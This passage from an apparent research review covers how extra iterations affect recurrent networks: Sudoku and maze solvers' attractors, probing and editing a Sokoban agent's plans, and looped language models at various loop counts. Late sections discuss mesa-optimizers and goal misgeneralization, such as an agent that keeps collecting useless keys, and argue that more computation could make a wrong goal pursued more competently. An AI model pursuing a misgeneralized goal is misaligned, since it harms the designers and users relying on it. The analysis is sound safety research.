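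HRM always begins from the same state, so running it again on the same puzzle gives the same result. Ren and Liu avoided this by relabelling the digits, for instance swapping all the 2s and 7s, which leaves the puzzle logically the same but makes HRM treat it as a new one. Running nine relabelled versions and taking a majority vote among the runs that halted raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the easier training puzzles and ten versions of the network saved during training raised it to 96.9%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* cites work that reached 97% by taking the answer from the first run to halt.

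Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" instead of reasoning. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes the same network as steadily refining a solution. Its evidence is that the average number of wrong cells falls over the 16 segments, and that later high-level states work slightly better than earlier ones when transplanted into an earlier segment. Both results are averaged over puzzles, so they don't rule out sudden jumps in individual runs. "Guessing" may also be too strong, since a run that gets most of the grid right before stalling has made a lot of progress.

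### Counting conflicts

Ren and Liu suggest that the wrong attractors might be local minima of some function that the network implicitly lowers. Their candidate counts violations of the Sudoku rules in the current answer ŷ:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat y) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\max\big(0,\ \text{count}(d,u)-1\big)$$

Here u runs over the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and count(d, u) is the number of times the digit d appears in u. A digit that appears twice in one of these adds 1, and one that appears three times adds 2. The total is zero exactly when the grid satisfies the rules.

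A 4 × 4 Sudoku, with digits 1 to 4 and 2 × 2 boxes, is large enough to show how a wrong answer can be a local minimum. Only two cells are missing:

```
? ? | 3 4
3 4 | 1 2
----+----
2 1 | 4 3
4 3 | 2 1
```

The first column already contains 2, 3 and 4, so the missing digits must be 1 and 2, in that order. The conflict counts for four possible answers are:

| Missing cells | Row conflicts | Column conflicts | Box conflicts | Total |
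|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a program has filled in 2, 1. Correcting either cell alone raises the count from 2 to 3, and any other single-cell change also raises it. A program that changes one cell at a time, and only when this lowers the count, would therefore stay at 2, 1 forever. To reach the solution, it must accept a higher count for one step or change both cells together.

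Ren and Liu found a similar shape in their example with rival attractors. The wrong attractor was at a shallow local minimum of the count. Along a straight line from there to the correct attractor, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero.

### What would show that the network minimizes the count

Ren and Liu warn that it would be "premature" to say that HRM optimizes this function. Any process that produces nearly correct grids will produce grids with few conflicts, whether or not it uses conflicts to choose its next step.

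The paper's own results on easy puzzles are evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that HRM only ever lowers the number of Sudoku rule violations. A correct grid has no violations, so a network that worked this way would stay there. HRM left correct grids for wrong ones, which must have raised the number of violations unless the new grid was another legal Sudoku that contradicted the given digits.

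That exception shows that the function ignores the given digits. Swapping the 1s and 2s in the small puzzle's solution would produce a grid that has no conflicts but contradicts the given digits. Minimizing the conflict count alone would not favor the correct grid over this one. A realistic candidate also needs a term for keeping the given digits.

With such a term added, one could test the idea by starting the network from many latent states and checking whether an update usually lowers the function. The most useful starting states would be those where correcting a cell creates conflicts, as in the small puzzle, because there a network that moved cells towards the correct answer would behave differently from one that avoided conflicts. Puzzles with contradictory clues would also be a good test. They have no solution, so a network that minimized the function should settle on grids with the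 fewest violations. Meeting the gradient condition would be stronger evidence than passing either test, but it is not necessary, since a network can lower a function at every iteration without following its gradient. Testing that condition would also require a smooth version of the count, because the count changes only in whole steps.

If HRM uses conflicts, interfering with its internal information about them should change its answers. To test this, Rodrigues and Kang first tried to detect conflicts from the latent states. By the last segment, they could tell with about 90% accuracy whether the current answer violated the rules. They then removed the directions in the latent state that carried this information, which harmed the answers no more than removing random directions did. HRM may store the information redundantly, in which case removing one copy would do little. Still, the presence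 of this information in the latent state is not evidence that HRM acts on it.

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which each iteration is a step of gradient descent on a learned energy. Hoover and colleagues also learned an energy, for mazes, but this one scores latent states. The method also adds a little noise and keeps the state on a sphere, so a single step can occasionally raise the energy. The network solved 99.9% of Sudoku-Extreme. One can calculate the energy that iteration lowers and compare it with the correctness of the answers, whereas HRM has no known quantity to use for this comparison.

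A learned energy can still have low points at wrong answers. Chen and colleagues therefore add a training term that rewards settling when the state gives the right answer and penalizes settling when it gives a wrong one. They also vary the number and size of the steps in training so that the energy works for more than one schedule.

### More iterations and more restarts

Huang and colleagues aimed to train networks whose attractors are the correct solutions. They changed the Tiny Recursive Model in two ways. Training starts each run from a random latent state, and every update adds a small amount of random noise. Each training run lasts at most 16 iterations, where an iteration is one supervised segment, as in the Tiny Recursive Model's paper.

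At test time the network can run for more iterations or restart from new random states. When there are several runs, the answer comes from the one with the smallest final residual.

| Iterations per run | Runs | Sudoku-Extreme | Mazes with one shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| 64 | 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

They also ran the network for 1,024 iterations, or about 43,000 layers, on a sample of 2,048 of the Sudokus. With a single run, accuracy rose from 84.3% at 16 iterations to 96.1% at 1,024. On the same sample, 128 runs of 64 iterations each reached 97.9%, using eight times as much computation as the single run of 1,024. So a network trained for 16 iterations can keep improving when run for many more, but the score above 99% on the full collection depends on the restarts.

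An attractor landscape is the set of attractors a network has for a given input, along with the regions of starting states that lead to each. Huang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of landscape to explain when extra computation helps, and they drew examples of all four by running networks on 256 Sudokus from 512 random starting states.

| Attractors for the input | More iterations | More restarts |
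|---|---|---|
| None is correct | do not help | do not help |
| Some are correct and some spurious | help only runs that are already heading for a correct one | help most, because another start may lead to a correct one |
| One is correct, but few starts lead to it | can help runs that are only weakly drawn to it | help some runs find it |
| One is correct, and most starts lead to it | reliably improve the answer | add little |

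HRM's puzzles with rival attractors belong in the second row. This would explain why relabelling the digits helped HRM so much, because relabelling works like a restart. Huang and colleagues' two training changes mainly move puzzles from the second and third rows towards the fourth. One sign of this is that the network's accuracy on an individual maze depended much less on the random start after the changes, meaning the network became more path independent.

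### When no attractor is correct

The first row is the most relevant to the question of objectives, because the network can pass every check that doesn't require knowing the right answer and still be wrong. As it runs longer, the residual falls and the answer stops changing, and runs from different starting points may agree with each other. But every state the network can settle into reads out as a wrong answer, so more iterations don't bring it any closer to the right one.

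Huang and colleagues derive a condition under which a small residual does guarantee a correct answer. Suppose that near a fixed point z*, the update is a contraction with factor L, so that a state with residual r is at most r/(1 − L) away from z*. Suppose also that z* reads out as the correct answer, and let γ be the smallest lead that the readout gives any correct digit over its nearest rival. If moving the state by one unit changes such a lead by at most G, the answer is correct whenever

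$$r < (1-L)\,\frac{\gamma}{G}$$

The inequality also holds when z* reads out as a wrong grid with lead γ, so a residual below the same limit guarantees that the network outputs that wrong grid.

With the original Tiny Recursive Model, choosing the most converged of several runs could give worse results than a majority vote, because some of the best-converged runs had settled on spurious attractors. It gave better results than the vote only after Huang and colleagues changed the training.

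A landscape can also fail to match the score because the score accepts only one of several correct answers. In the maze collection released with HRM, the task is to find a shortest path, but most of the mazes have several and the data mark only one as correct. Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on this collection stayed at the same accuracy or got slightly worse with more iterations, while networks trained on mazes with a single shortest path improved. They think the ambiguous labels create several weak, competing attractors. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that some of the Tiny Recursive Model's "errors" on the same collection were valid alternative solutions. An apparent loss of accuracy could therefore be partly due to a network moving from one valid path to another. This would also complicate Ren and Liu's finding that HRM's failures on these mazes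 come mostly from answers that do not stay stable.

A network with no correct attractor may lack competence or may have a wrong objective. Its attractors might be unrelated mistakes, which would suggest a lack of competence, or they might all satisfy some other rule, as the maze solver's answers satisfied dead-end filling. Conflict cases are needed to distinguish these possibilities, because neither the residual nor the number of restarts that agree can do so.

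### Two ways of training for stable solutions

Two other designs from 2026 are meant to prevent wrong end points. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) describe Attractor Models, a variant of deep equilibrium models. Their puzzle solver replaces the Tiny Recursive Model's inner loop, which runs a set number of updates, with a numerical search for the fixed point.

They justify this design by pointing to the problem in the one-number network z′ = az + bx, whose output could be right at the trained depth and wrong in the limit. Training on the limit itself, bx/(1 − a), would force b = 1 − a, so the limit would be x for any a between −1 and 1. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad note that ordinary training leaves looped language models open to the same problem.

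They also argue that their training keeps the block stable. In the one-number case, the training signal through the fixed point contains the factor 1/(1 − a), which is 2 when a is 0.5, 100 when a is 0.99, and grows without limit as a approaches 1, the edge of stability. They expect this growth to stop training from crossing that edge. For the puzzles, however, they use an approximation that in effect keeps a limited number of terms of the factor's series, 1 + a + a² + …, and that sum stays finite at the edge. It is therefore less certain that training keeps the puzzle networks stable than it would be with the exact calculation.

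Solving for a fixed point is not enough to make the answers correct. With 7 million parameters, the Attractor Model solved 54.3% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 74.7% for a Tiny Recursive Model of the same size. With 27 million, it solved 91.4%, while the Tiny Recursive Model at that size solved none. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad think solving for the fixed point has a regularizing effect that larger networks need.

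They also built language models in which an ordinary transformer proposes the solver's starting state. During training, the proposals moved so close to the fixed point that a single solver step gave the best results and further steps added almost nothing. Extra iterations can do little to change an answer when the network starts near its fixed point.

*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the wrong end points more directly. It trains a network to recover a finished puzzle from a mixture of the solution and random noise. The network also receives its own previous guess as input, and at test time it keeps feeding each new guess back in. Such networks are usually trained on guesses from a single pass, so they don't learn to correct the kinds of error found in guesses that come from many passes at test time.

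This version solved 32.6% of Sudoku-Extreme, and its failures closely resemble those expected in the landscape without a correct attractor. As it ran longer, its guesses changed less and less, while the probability it gave to the correct digits fell, so it was settling on wrong answers with increasing confidence. To test how well the residual separates right answers from wrong ones, Helbling and colleagues measured the probability that a random right answer has a smaller residual than a random wrong one. It was 0.50, no better than chance.

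Their remedy, Fixed-Point Forcing, runs the network on its own guesses during training, then trains it to give the correct solution from the resulting guess. Wrong guesses that the network would otherwise have confirmed become training examples for it to correct. Accuracy rose to 99.2% on average over three training runs, and the score for the residual rose to 1.00. The network's design and basic loss stayed the same.

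Attractor Models are trained at the end point, so that it exists and gives the correct answer on the training puzzles, whereas Fixed-Point Forcing trains the states on the way there, including wrong ones, so that the network does not settle on them. The evidence for Fixed-Point Forcing is stronger, because Helbling and colleagues measured convergence and correctness together before and after the change in training. They still describe convergence only as a sign of success, not a formal certificate, since new puzzles may have wrong attractors that training did not affect.

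### What decides which answer a run reaches

*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) examines how the starting state affects several published puzzle solvers, including the network of Huang and colleagues with its noise switched off. For each puzzle, the study varies only the starting state, across a two-dimensional slice of the latent space, and maps how long the network takes to settle. On hard puzzles, the boundaries in this map are fractal, with finer detail at every magnification. Near such a boundary, a tiny change in the starting state can change the outcome of the run, even with the same weights, puzzle and number of iterations.

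The input also helps determine which attractors exist. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) changes how the puzzle conditions the updates in small networks for 4 × 4 Sudoku. It uses 51 computer-assisted proofs to show that such changes can remove a wrong attractor. Removing one did not always lead to the right answer, however. When the networks then ran for more iterations, some still ended on a wrong answer, usually a different one from before.

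The latent state can also carry some of the problem itself. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced HRM's high-level state with one from another Sudoku, the output shifted towards that puzzle and overwrote some of the given digits. Bansal and colleagues' maze network, which has input injection, recovered from such a swap. HRM also has input injection, but the replacement state contains a draft answer to the other puzzle, so some carry-over is to be expected, especially if the swap comes late in the run.

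Without added noise, the weights and the input thus determine the network's attractors, and which starting states lead to each, before the first iteration. Training can move the attractors, as Fixed-Point Forcing did, and a different puzzle has different ones. Running the network for longer cannot add an attractor or change the answer an attractor gives when read out. It only moves the state further along a path that the starting state has already determined. If the attractor is a cycle, the answer may also depend on when the run stops, and *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) notes more generally that the solution can depend on the chosen depth.

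A sudden change of answer late in a run is therefore weak evidence of a change of objective. When HRM leaves a wrong grid after ten segments and finds the right one, its state has moved within an unchanged landscape. The change would be more significant if one attractor served the intended objective and another competently served a different one. The number of iterations and the starting state could then determine which of two objectives learned in training the network pursued. None of these Sudoku studies found such a pair. In Ren and Liu's example, the wrong attractor was a grid with a few conflicts left, which looks like an unfinished attempt at the same puzzle.

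## Studies of a game-playing agent given extra thinking time

The maze and Sudoku networks produce a single answer and receive no reward, so they may not have objectives at all. An agent that makes many moves to earn a reward is more likely to have one. Researchers have learned to read and rewrite the plans of one such agent, trained on the puzzle game Sokoban. Extra iterations often change what it tries to do first, which raises the question of whether its objective changes too.

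### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Most levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

Guez and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning alone, without giving it the rules of the game or a search procedure. Its shared block is a stack of three layers, and the three iterations before each move all receive the current view of the board, x_t:

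$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, x_t), x_t), x_t)$$

The latent state has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square.

Guez and colleagues looked for behavioural signs of planning, one of which was doing better with more time. To test for this, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A recurrent network whose state was not laid out like the board did not improve.

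*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* repeats this on a new copy of the agent, with 1.29 million weights, and calls each forced pause a thinking step. During a thinking step, the agent receives the same view again and runs its usual three iterations, but the program ignores the action it chooses. The agent's training episodes lasted up to 120 moves, or 360 iterations, so a few thinking steps don't take it far beyond its training depth, unlike the long runs with the maze networks. They mainly let the agent do more of its computation before the first push.

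The copy had the reward described earlier: 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, minus 0.1 for each step. Guez and colleagues give a step penalty of 0.01 in their appendix, so the copy had a stronger incentive to finish quickly.

### More levels solved, and a few lost

Six thinking steps raised the copy's success rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. The agent solved 6.9% of the levels only with these steps and 2.2% only without them. With them, it also finished 19% of the levels with a higher total reward and 5% with a lower one. Success dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

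In the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, its usual mistake without them was acting too soon. It put the first box on a target about four moves too early. In one example, without thinking steps, it moved box C one square to the right, then pushed box A towards its target and blocked the way for box B. With six thinking steps, it placed A first, which left room for B and then C.

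The agent also sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The study gives good evidence that most of this pacing serves to gain thinking time. Giving the agent six thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles that otherwise occurred in the first five moves. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path as it had after circling for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions of the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than the usual step penalty. These versions stood still more often, but the total number of steps spent circling or waiting stayed about the same.

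Training appears to have taught the agent to delay a push until its plan is ready. This is consistent with the agent using extra iterations to earn the same reward more reliably, but we can't tell from behaviour alone what the iterations do.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the latent state of their own copy of the agent. They used linear probes, simple formulas trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that the agent never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square.

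The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues then gave the agent five thinking steps, which added 15 iterations, and read the plan after each iteration. The plan matched the agent's later behaviour better with more iterations.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports similar results. Its probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 moves ahead. On hard levels, the score for how well the decoded plan matched later behaviour rose by 0.96 points per step while the agent paced, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes. An agent can also get extra iterations by making ordinary moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies Bush and colleagues' probes to Sokoban models of different depths. The shallower model did less planning before each move, but it seems to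 have caught up over the next few moves and solved nearly as many levels.

The agent might not use the plan, even though it is readable. Rodrigues and Kang, for example, removed information about rule violations from a Sudoku solver without much effect. Bush and colleagues tested this by rewriting the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the numbers for the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the required direction to those for the first square of the long route. If the agent uses the plan, it should then choose the long route, which it otherwise avoids.

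It did so in 90% to 99% of the levels about its own path, depending on the layer changed, and in 56% to 81% of the levels about boxes. Random patterns of similar size worked in only 28% to 34% of the path levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes a harder test, on standard levels that require long plans. Changing the planned direction of a box made the agent push it that way in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the new direction would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Changing the plan for the agent's own movement had much less effect (7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures). The agent therefore seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes.

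When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. Bansal and colleagues' maze network similarly returned to the right path after they replaced its latent state. In both cases, further iterations undid the effect of overwriting the state. Whatever leads the agent back to sensible plans must therefore be outside the part of the state that the researchers overwrote.

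### Corridors that require foresight

Bush and colleagues also designed levels that punish haste. This simplified version has two boxes, B and C, and two targets, T and U. The player is @, and # marks a wall:

```
# # # # # # # # # #
# . . # # # # # # #
# @ B T . . . C U #
# . . # # # # # # #
# . . # # # # # # #
# # # # # # # # # #
```

One step to the right puts B on T and earns a point at once, but B then blocks the corridor, and the player can never get C onto U. The solution takes 21 moves: push B down out of the way, walk along the corridor, push C onto U, and come back for B.

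In the real levels, the corridor was 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long, with 80 levels of each length. The agent solved at least half of the 2-square levels without thinking steps, but needed one, two and three steps to solve at least half of the 6-, 10- and 14-square levels, respectively. Bush and colleagues show five of the 14-square levels in detail. The agent failed all five without thinking steps and solved them all with five steps. In a separate set of 200 similar levels, it solved none without thinking steps and the vast majority with them.

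The decoded plans show how the change happens. At first, the agent plans to push the nearby box onto the target. Meanwhile, its planned path to the far box grows backwards from the end of the corridor, a few squares at a time. When this path reaches the entrance, it crosses the target, where the nearby box would block it. The agent then changes its plan for the nearby box and pushes it aside.

Bush and colleagues produced the same result without the extra time by adding the pattern for "the agent will step here" at the entrance to the corridor, as if the planned path had already extended back that far. Given this missing information about the route, the agent could solve levels that it otherwise always failed.

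### Subgoals and ends

A subgoal is something an agent pursues as a step in its plan towards something else. An end is the goal of the whole plan. In Sokoban, pushing a particular box to the left-hand target is a subgoal, and getting all the boxes onto targets is the end.

Subgoals can change within a few iterations. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the plan after the first three iterations sends two boxes, one at the upper left and one at the lower left, to the leftmost target. Only one box fits there, and the upper box can't reach any other target. During the fourth and fifth iterations, the plan changes:

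| Iterations | Upper-left box | Lower-left box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | leftmost target | leftmost target |
| after 5 | leftmost target | a target at the top |

These are the ordinary iterations of the agent's first two moves, without any forced pause. Both plans are meant to put every box on a target, and the second removes a conflict that made the first impossible. Someone who knew only where each plan sent the lower box might mistake this revision for a change of objective.

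*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* shows a rare level in which the agent alternates between two subgoals until time runs out. It puts one box on a target, removes it, puts a second box on the same target, and repeats. Each exchange gains a point and loses one, and every step is penalized, so continuing only lowers the agent's total reward. The agent is failing to settle a conflict between two subgoals, and it would be odd to say that it acquires a new objective every few moves.

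The corridor levels are harder to interpret because the change there affects the whole course of the game. Without thinking steps, the agent behaves as if its objective were to get some box onto a target as soon as possible, but with enough of them, it behaves as if its objective were to finish the level. The two objectives call for different moves in these levels, so the agent's behavior can distinguish between them.

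Several reasons favor the explanation that the agent plans better for the same reward. In the small level above, the hasty push earns 1 point, but the agent then loses 12 points in step penalties if it continues to the limit of 120 moves, for a total of −11. Finishing in 21 moves earns 12 points and loses 2.1, for a total of 9.9. Training also gives earlier rewards somewhat more weight, but not enough to reverse this order. The patient solution therefore scores higher under the training reward at every iteration count, so the hasty push is a mistake.

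The decoded plans support the same conclusion. While the agent still plans the hasty push, it is already extending a path to the far box, which would serve no purpose if its only objective were one quick point.

In longer corridors, the agent needs more iterations before it switches from scoring quick points to finishing levels. This is what one would expect if the agent has to build its plan backward from the far end. If it switched after a fixed number of iterations, the change would come at about the same time in every corridor.

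The agent tends to be hasty when it has little time, but this doesn't require a second objective, because haste can be a compromise between speed and care that serves the reward. The penalty for each step may have encouraged this haste, since solving most levels quickly can earn more reward than solving a few more of them slowly.

### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to examine the weights that produce the plan. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which store planned moves. For example, in a channel for moving boxes to the right, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there.

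To check this, they erased the information some channels carried over from earlier moves and let the agent continue. Erasing all the path channels reduced the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels erased.

They found four main parts in the process that builds a plan:

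1. Some weights detect boxes and targets and start short pieces of route next to them.
2. Others, the plan extension kernels, lengthen each piece by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They prefer to continue straight and turn mainly when the way is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the route, which erases it and lets another route grow.
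4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This helps locate the agent's objective. The subgoals are numbers in the latent state, so any iteration can overwrite them. The tendency to connect boxes with targets comes from the weights, which stay the same, so more iterations lengthen, erase and replace routes but do not alter the rules that start them at boxes and targets.

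Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. High numbers mark promising moves, and the competition selects between them. They therefore call the agent a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that pursues a goal through its own search.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent's criterion for choosing a route differs slightly from the reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a long route should have a lower value than a short one, but the numbers in the path channels don't depend on length. The agent usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target first. To test which criterion the agent follows, they wrote two unfinished routes into the starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing only its last two squares. The agent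 completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one.

This conflict case depends on the latent state instead of the level. "Take the shortest route" predicts the same choice both times, while "take the route that connects first and most strongly" predicts what the agent did. So the agent has a fixed criterion that is slightly wrong, which usually goes unnoticed because it picks the same route as the right one. The difference is small, since both routes bring the box to a target and six extra squares lower the score by roughly 0.6 points out of a possible 14 or so.

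The experiment varied how much of each route was already complete. It did not test whether more thinking time would correct the choice. The mechanism suggests it would not, because the winning route suppresses its rival, and further iterations should only strengthen the winner.

### Deeper pattern recognition or search

It is less clear that the agent searches. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* defines search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and choosing the one with the highest value. Extra iterations may just act as extra layers, which can help a network recognize more complicated patterns on a board, such as "a box at the entrance of a corridor with another box inside", without comparing any plans.

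Some of the evidence supports the sceptic. In the same study, the researchers trained an ordinary network with no memory between moves, and a probe could read a plan from its layers about as well as from the recurrent agent. The plan became more accurate from the early layers to the middle ones, so a plan can improve with depth without recurrence. In the recurrent agent, the researchers could read the estimate of total future reward very accurately, but they found no separate values for alternative plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed also did not depend clearly on how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not perform search as they define it.

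Bush and colleagues lean towards the opposite view. They cite as evidence that the agent's routes grow from both ends and that longer corridors need more thinking. In other tests, they added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, and the agent found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent found the shortcut in some levels and kept its old plan in others.

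The path-channel experiments are the strongest reply because they test a particular mechanism. If negative numbers at walls erase bad routes, making them positive should stop the erasure. In one example, the agent planned a route straight through a wall after this change. Over many levels, the change kept the neighbouring part of the plan in place in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold the next few moves. The lower figure does not clearly count against the mechanism, because negative numbers in those channels also have other uses.

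The dispute is partly about wording, because any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of iterations is equivalent to a deep network whose layers share weights, so "more layers" and "more search" can describe the same computation. This agent's layers extend routes, erase those that hit obstacles, and let the rest compete. This goes beyond matching a board to a stored pattern, but stops short of scoring complete plans and picking the best. The copy failed on levels with long zigzag corridors at sizes of 16 × 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. Taufeeque and colleagues traced failures on large levels to routes that fade as they lengthen. Strengthening the relevant weights by a factor of 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25.

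They also can't yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box for another, or why small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter its plan. Their account of the agent's criterion is therefore incomplete. It also covers only this design and this game, although they found the same main structures in four more training runs.

Suboptimality alignment, in which a better search reveals a wrong aim, does not require an agent to search in the strictest sense. It can occur whenever extra iterations let the agent find new plans by a criterion that training did not fully check. Extra iterations do let the Sokoban agent find new plans, but its criterion matches the designers' wishes so closely that plans that are better by that criterion are almost always better for the designers too.

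### More thinking for an agent with a wrong goal

The result could be quite different if the agent had learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues this for agents that plan using a model of how the world works and a model of what earns reward. An agent with a poor world model fails through incompetence, and improving that model helps. But if the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

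Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, and it learned to collect keys. In new levels with more keys than it could use, it kept collecting them. With extra thinking time, a recurrent version of this agent might find a shorter route to all the useless keys. Its objective would be the same, but it would do more damage.

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of thinking steps in a game-playing agent with a known misgeneralized goal. The CoinRun agent was unsuitable for such an experiment because it was not recurrent. The Sokoban studies varied the thinking time of a recurrent agent, but that agent had learned the right goal. Claims about how more iterations affect the behaviour of an agent with a wrong goal are therefore predictions from theory.

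## Measurements of looped language models at different loop counts

The Sokoban agent had a single reward, and extra thinking steps mostly helped it earn more of that reward. A language model that answers requests has to both help the user and refuse to help with harm. These conflict when a request is harmful, because a model that only tried to help would answer it. Several groups have run looped language models on harmful requests at different loop counts.

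### Ouro and Huginn

Most of the measurements are of Ouro, which normally runs four loops, and Huginn, which averaged 32 loops in training. Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and its 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48. Zhu and colleagues trained each Ouro model further on 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and programming, to make a "Thinking" version that reasons in text before answering.

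Loops five to eight are only partly beyond Ouro's training, although its developers describe them that way. They used eight loops for the first 3 trillion of the 7.7 trillion training tokens (pieces of words), then cut the number to four for the rest because eight caused sudden jumps in the loss. They built the larger model at that point by duplicating the 24 layers, so its full stack never ran more than four times in training.

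Unlike Ouro, Huginn receives the text again at every loop, which is called input injection. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight looped models from four families. They counted a token's latent state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones. In Huginn and the two other models with input injection, 98% to 100% of tokens settled, compared with 93% to 96% in Ouro-2.6B and only 10% to 19% in Ouro-1.4B. When they added strong random noise to the starting state, the models with input injection still answered the prompt, while Ouro wrote broken or unrelated text. Bansal and colleagues had found the same difference between maze networks with and without input injection.

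They also examined the attention heads, which select the words a transformer draws information from. In all eight models, the heads in the last layer of the repeated block kept the same roles from loop to loop. This is modest evidence that later loops continue the same computation, although a network could change what it does without changing which words its heads select.

### Accuracy beyond the training depth

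Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro at one to eight loops. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and OlympiadBench (competition problems in mathematics and science).

| Loops | 1.4B, MMLU | 2.6B, MMLU | 1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
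| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

The base models lose only two or three points by the eighth loop, while the larger Thinking model loses almost half its score. A Thinking model writes a long solution before it answers, so small errors in each token may add up.

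Other looped language models also gain little beyond their training depth. *dLoop* (2026) adds loops to a diffusion language model, which writes text by refining many words at once, and trains it with up to three extra loops. On school mathematics, the model scored 79.2% with two extra loops, 78.2% with three, 78.1% with four and 78.4% with five. In *UpLoop* (2026), the average score of a model trained with three loops rose from 58.07 to 58.55 with a fourth, though the gain varied greatly between subjects. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Huginn for 16 loops, only half of its average training depth. Its predictions of the next word in a prompt improved over those loops, with 95% of the improvement in the first ten or fewer.

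Even within the training range, the benefit of extra loops depends on the task. Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models*, ran four recent models at one to three loops. One model's score on science questions rose from 59% to 75% with the second loop and did not improve with the third. Another model, Inkling 2 Mini, scored between 46% and 49% on school mathematics at all three loop counts. Zhao and Tang cite a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that extra loops help Inkling 2 Mini follow longer chains of lookups, much as they helped Kohli and colleagues' small transformers.

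Unlike the maze solver, none of these language models kept improving for thousands of iterations. Training only loosely constrains their behaviour at loop counts it did not include.

### Choosing the number of loops for each token

The average gains are small partly because extra loops help some tokens and harm others. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) added loops to an ordinary language model and measured its loss on each token after the first and last loops. With Ouro's design and two loops, the loss barely changed for 52% of tokens, rose for 22% and fell for only about a quarter.

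An adaptive looped transformer sets the number of loops separately for each token. Ouro does this with an exit gate, a small component that computes a probability of stopping after each loop. The model stops once the accumulated probability passes a threshold set by the user. You et al. train a similar component, the decider, together with the rest of the network. During training, the network runs one more loop than the decider selected, to test whether the loss on that token falls. The decider learns to continue when another loop gives a worthwhile improvement and to stop otherwise.

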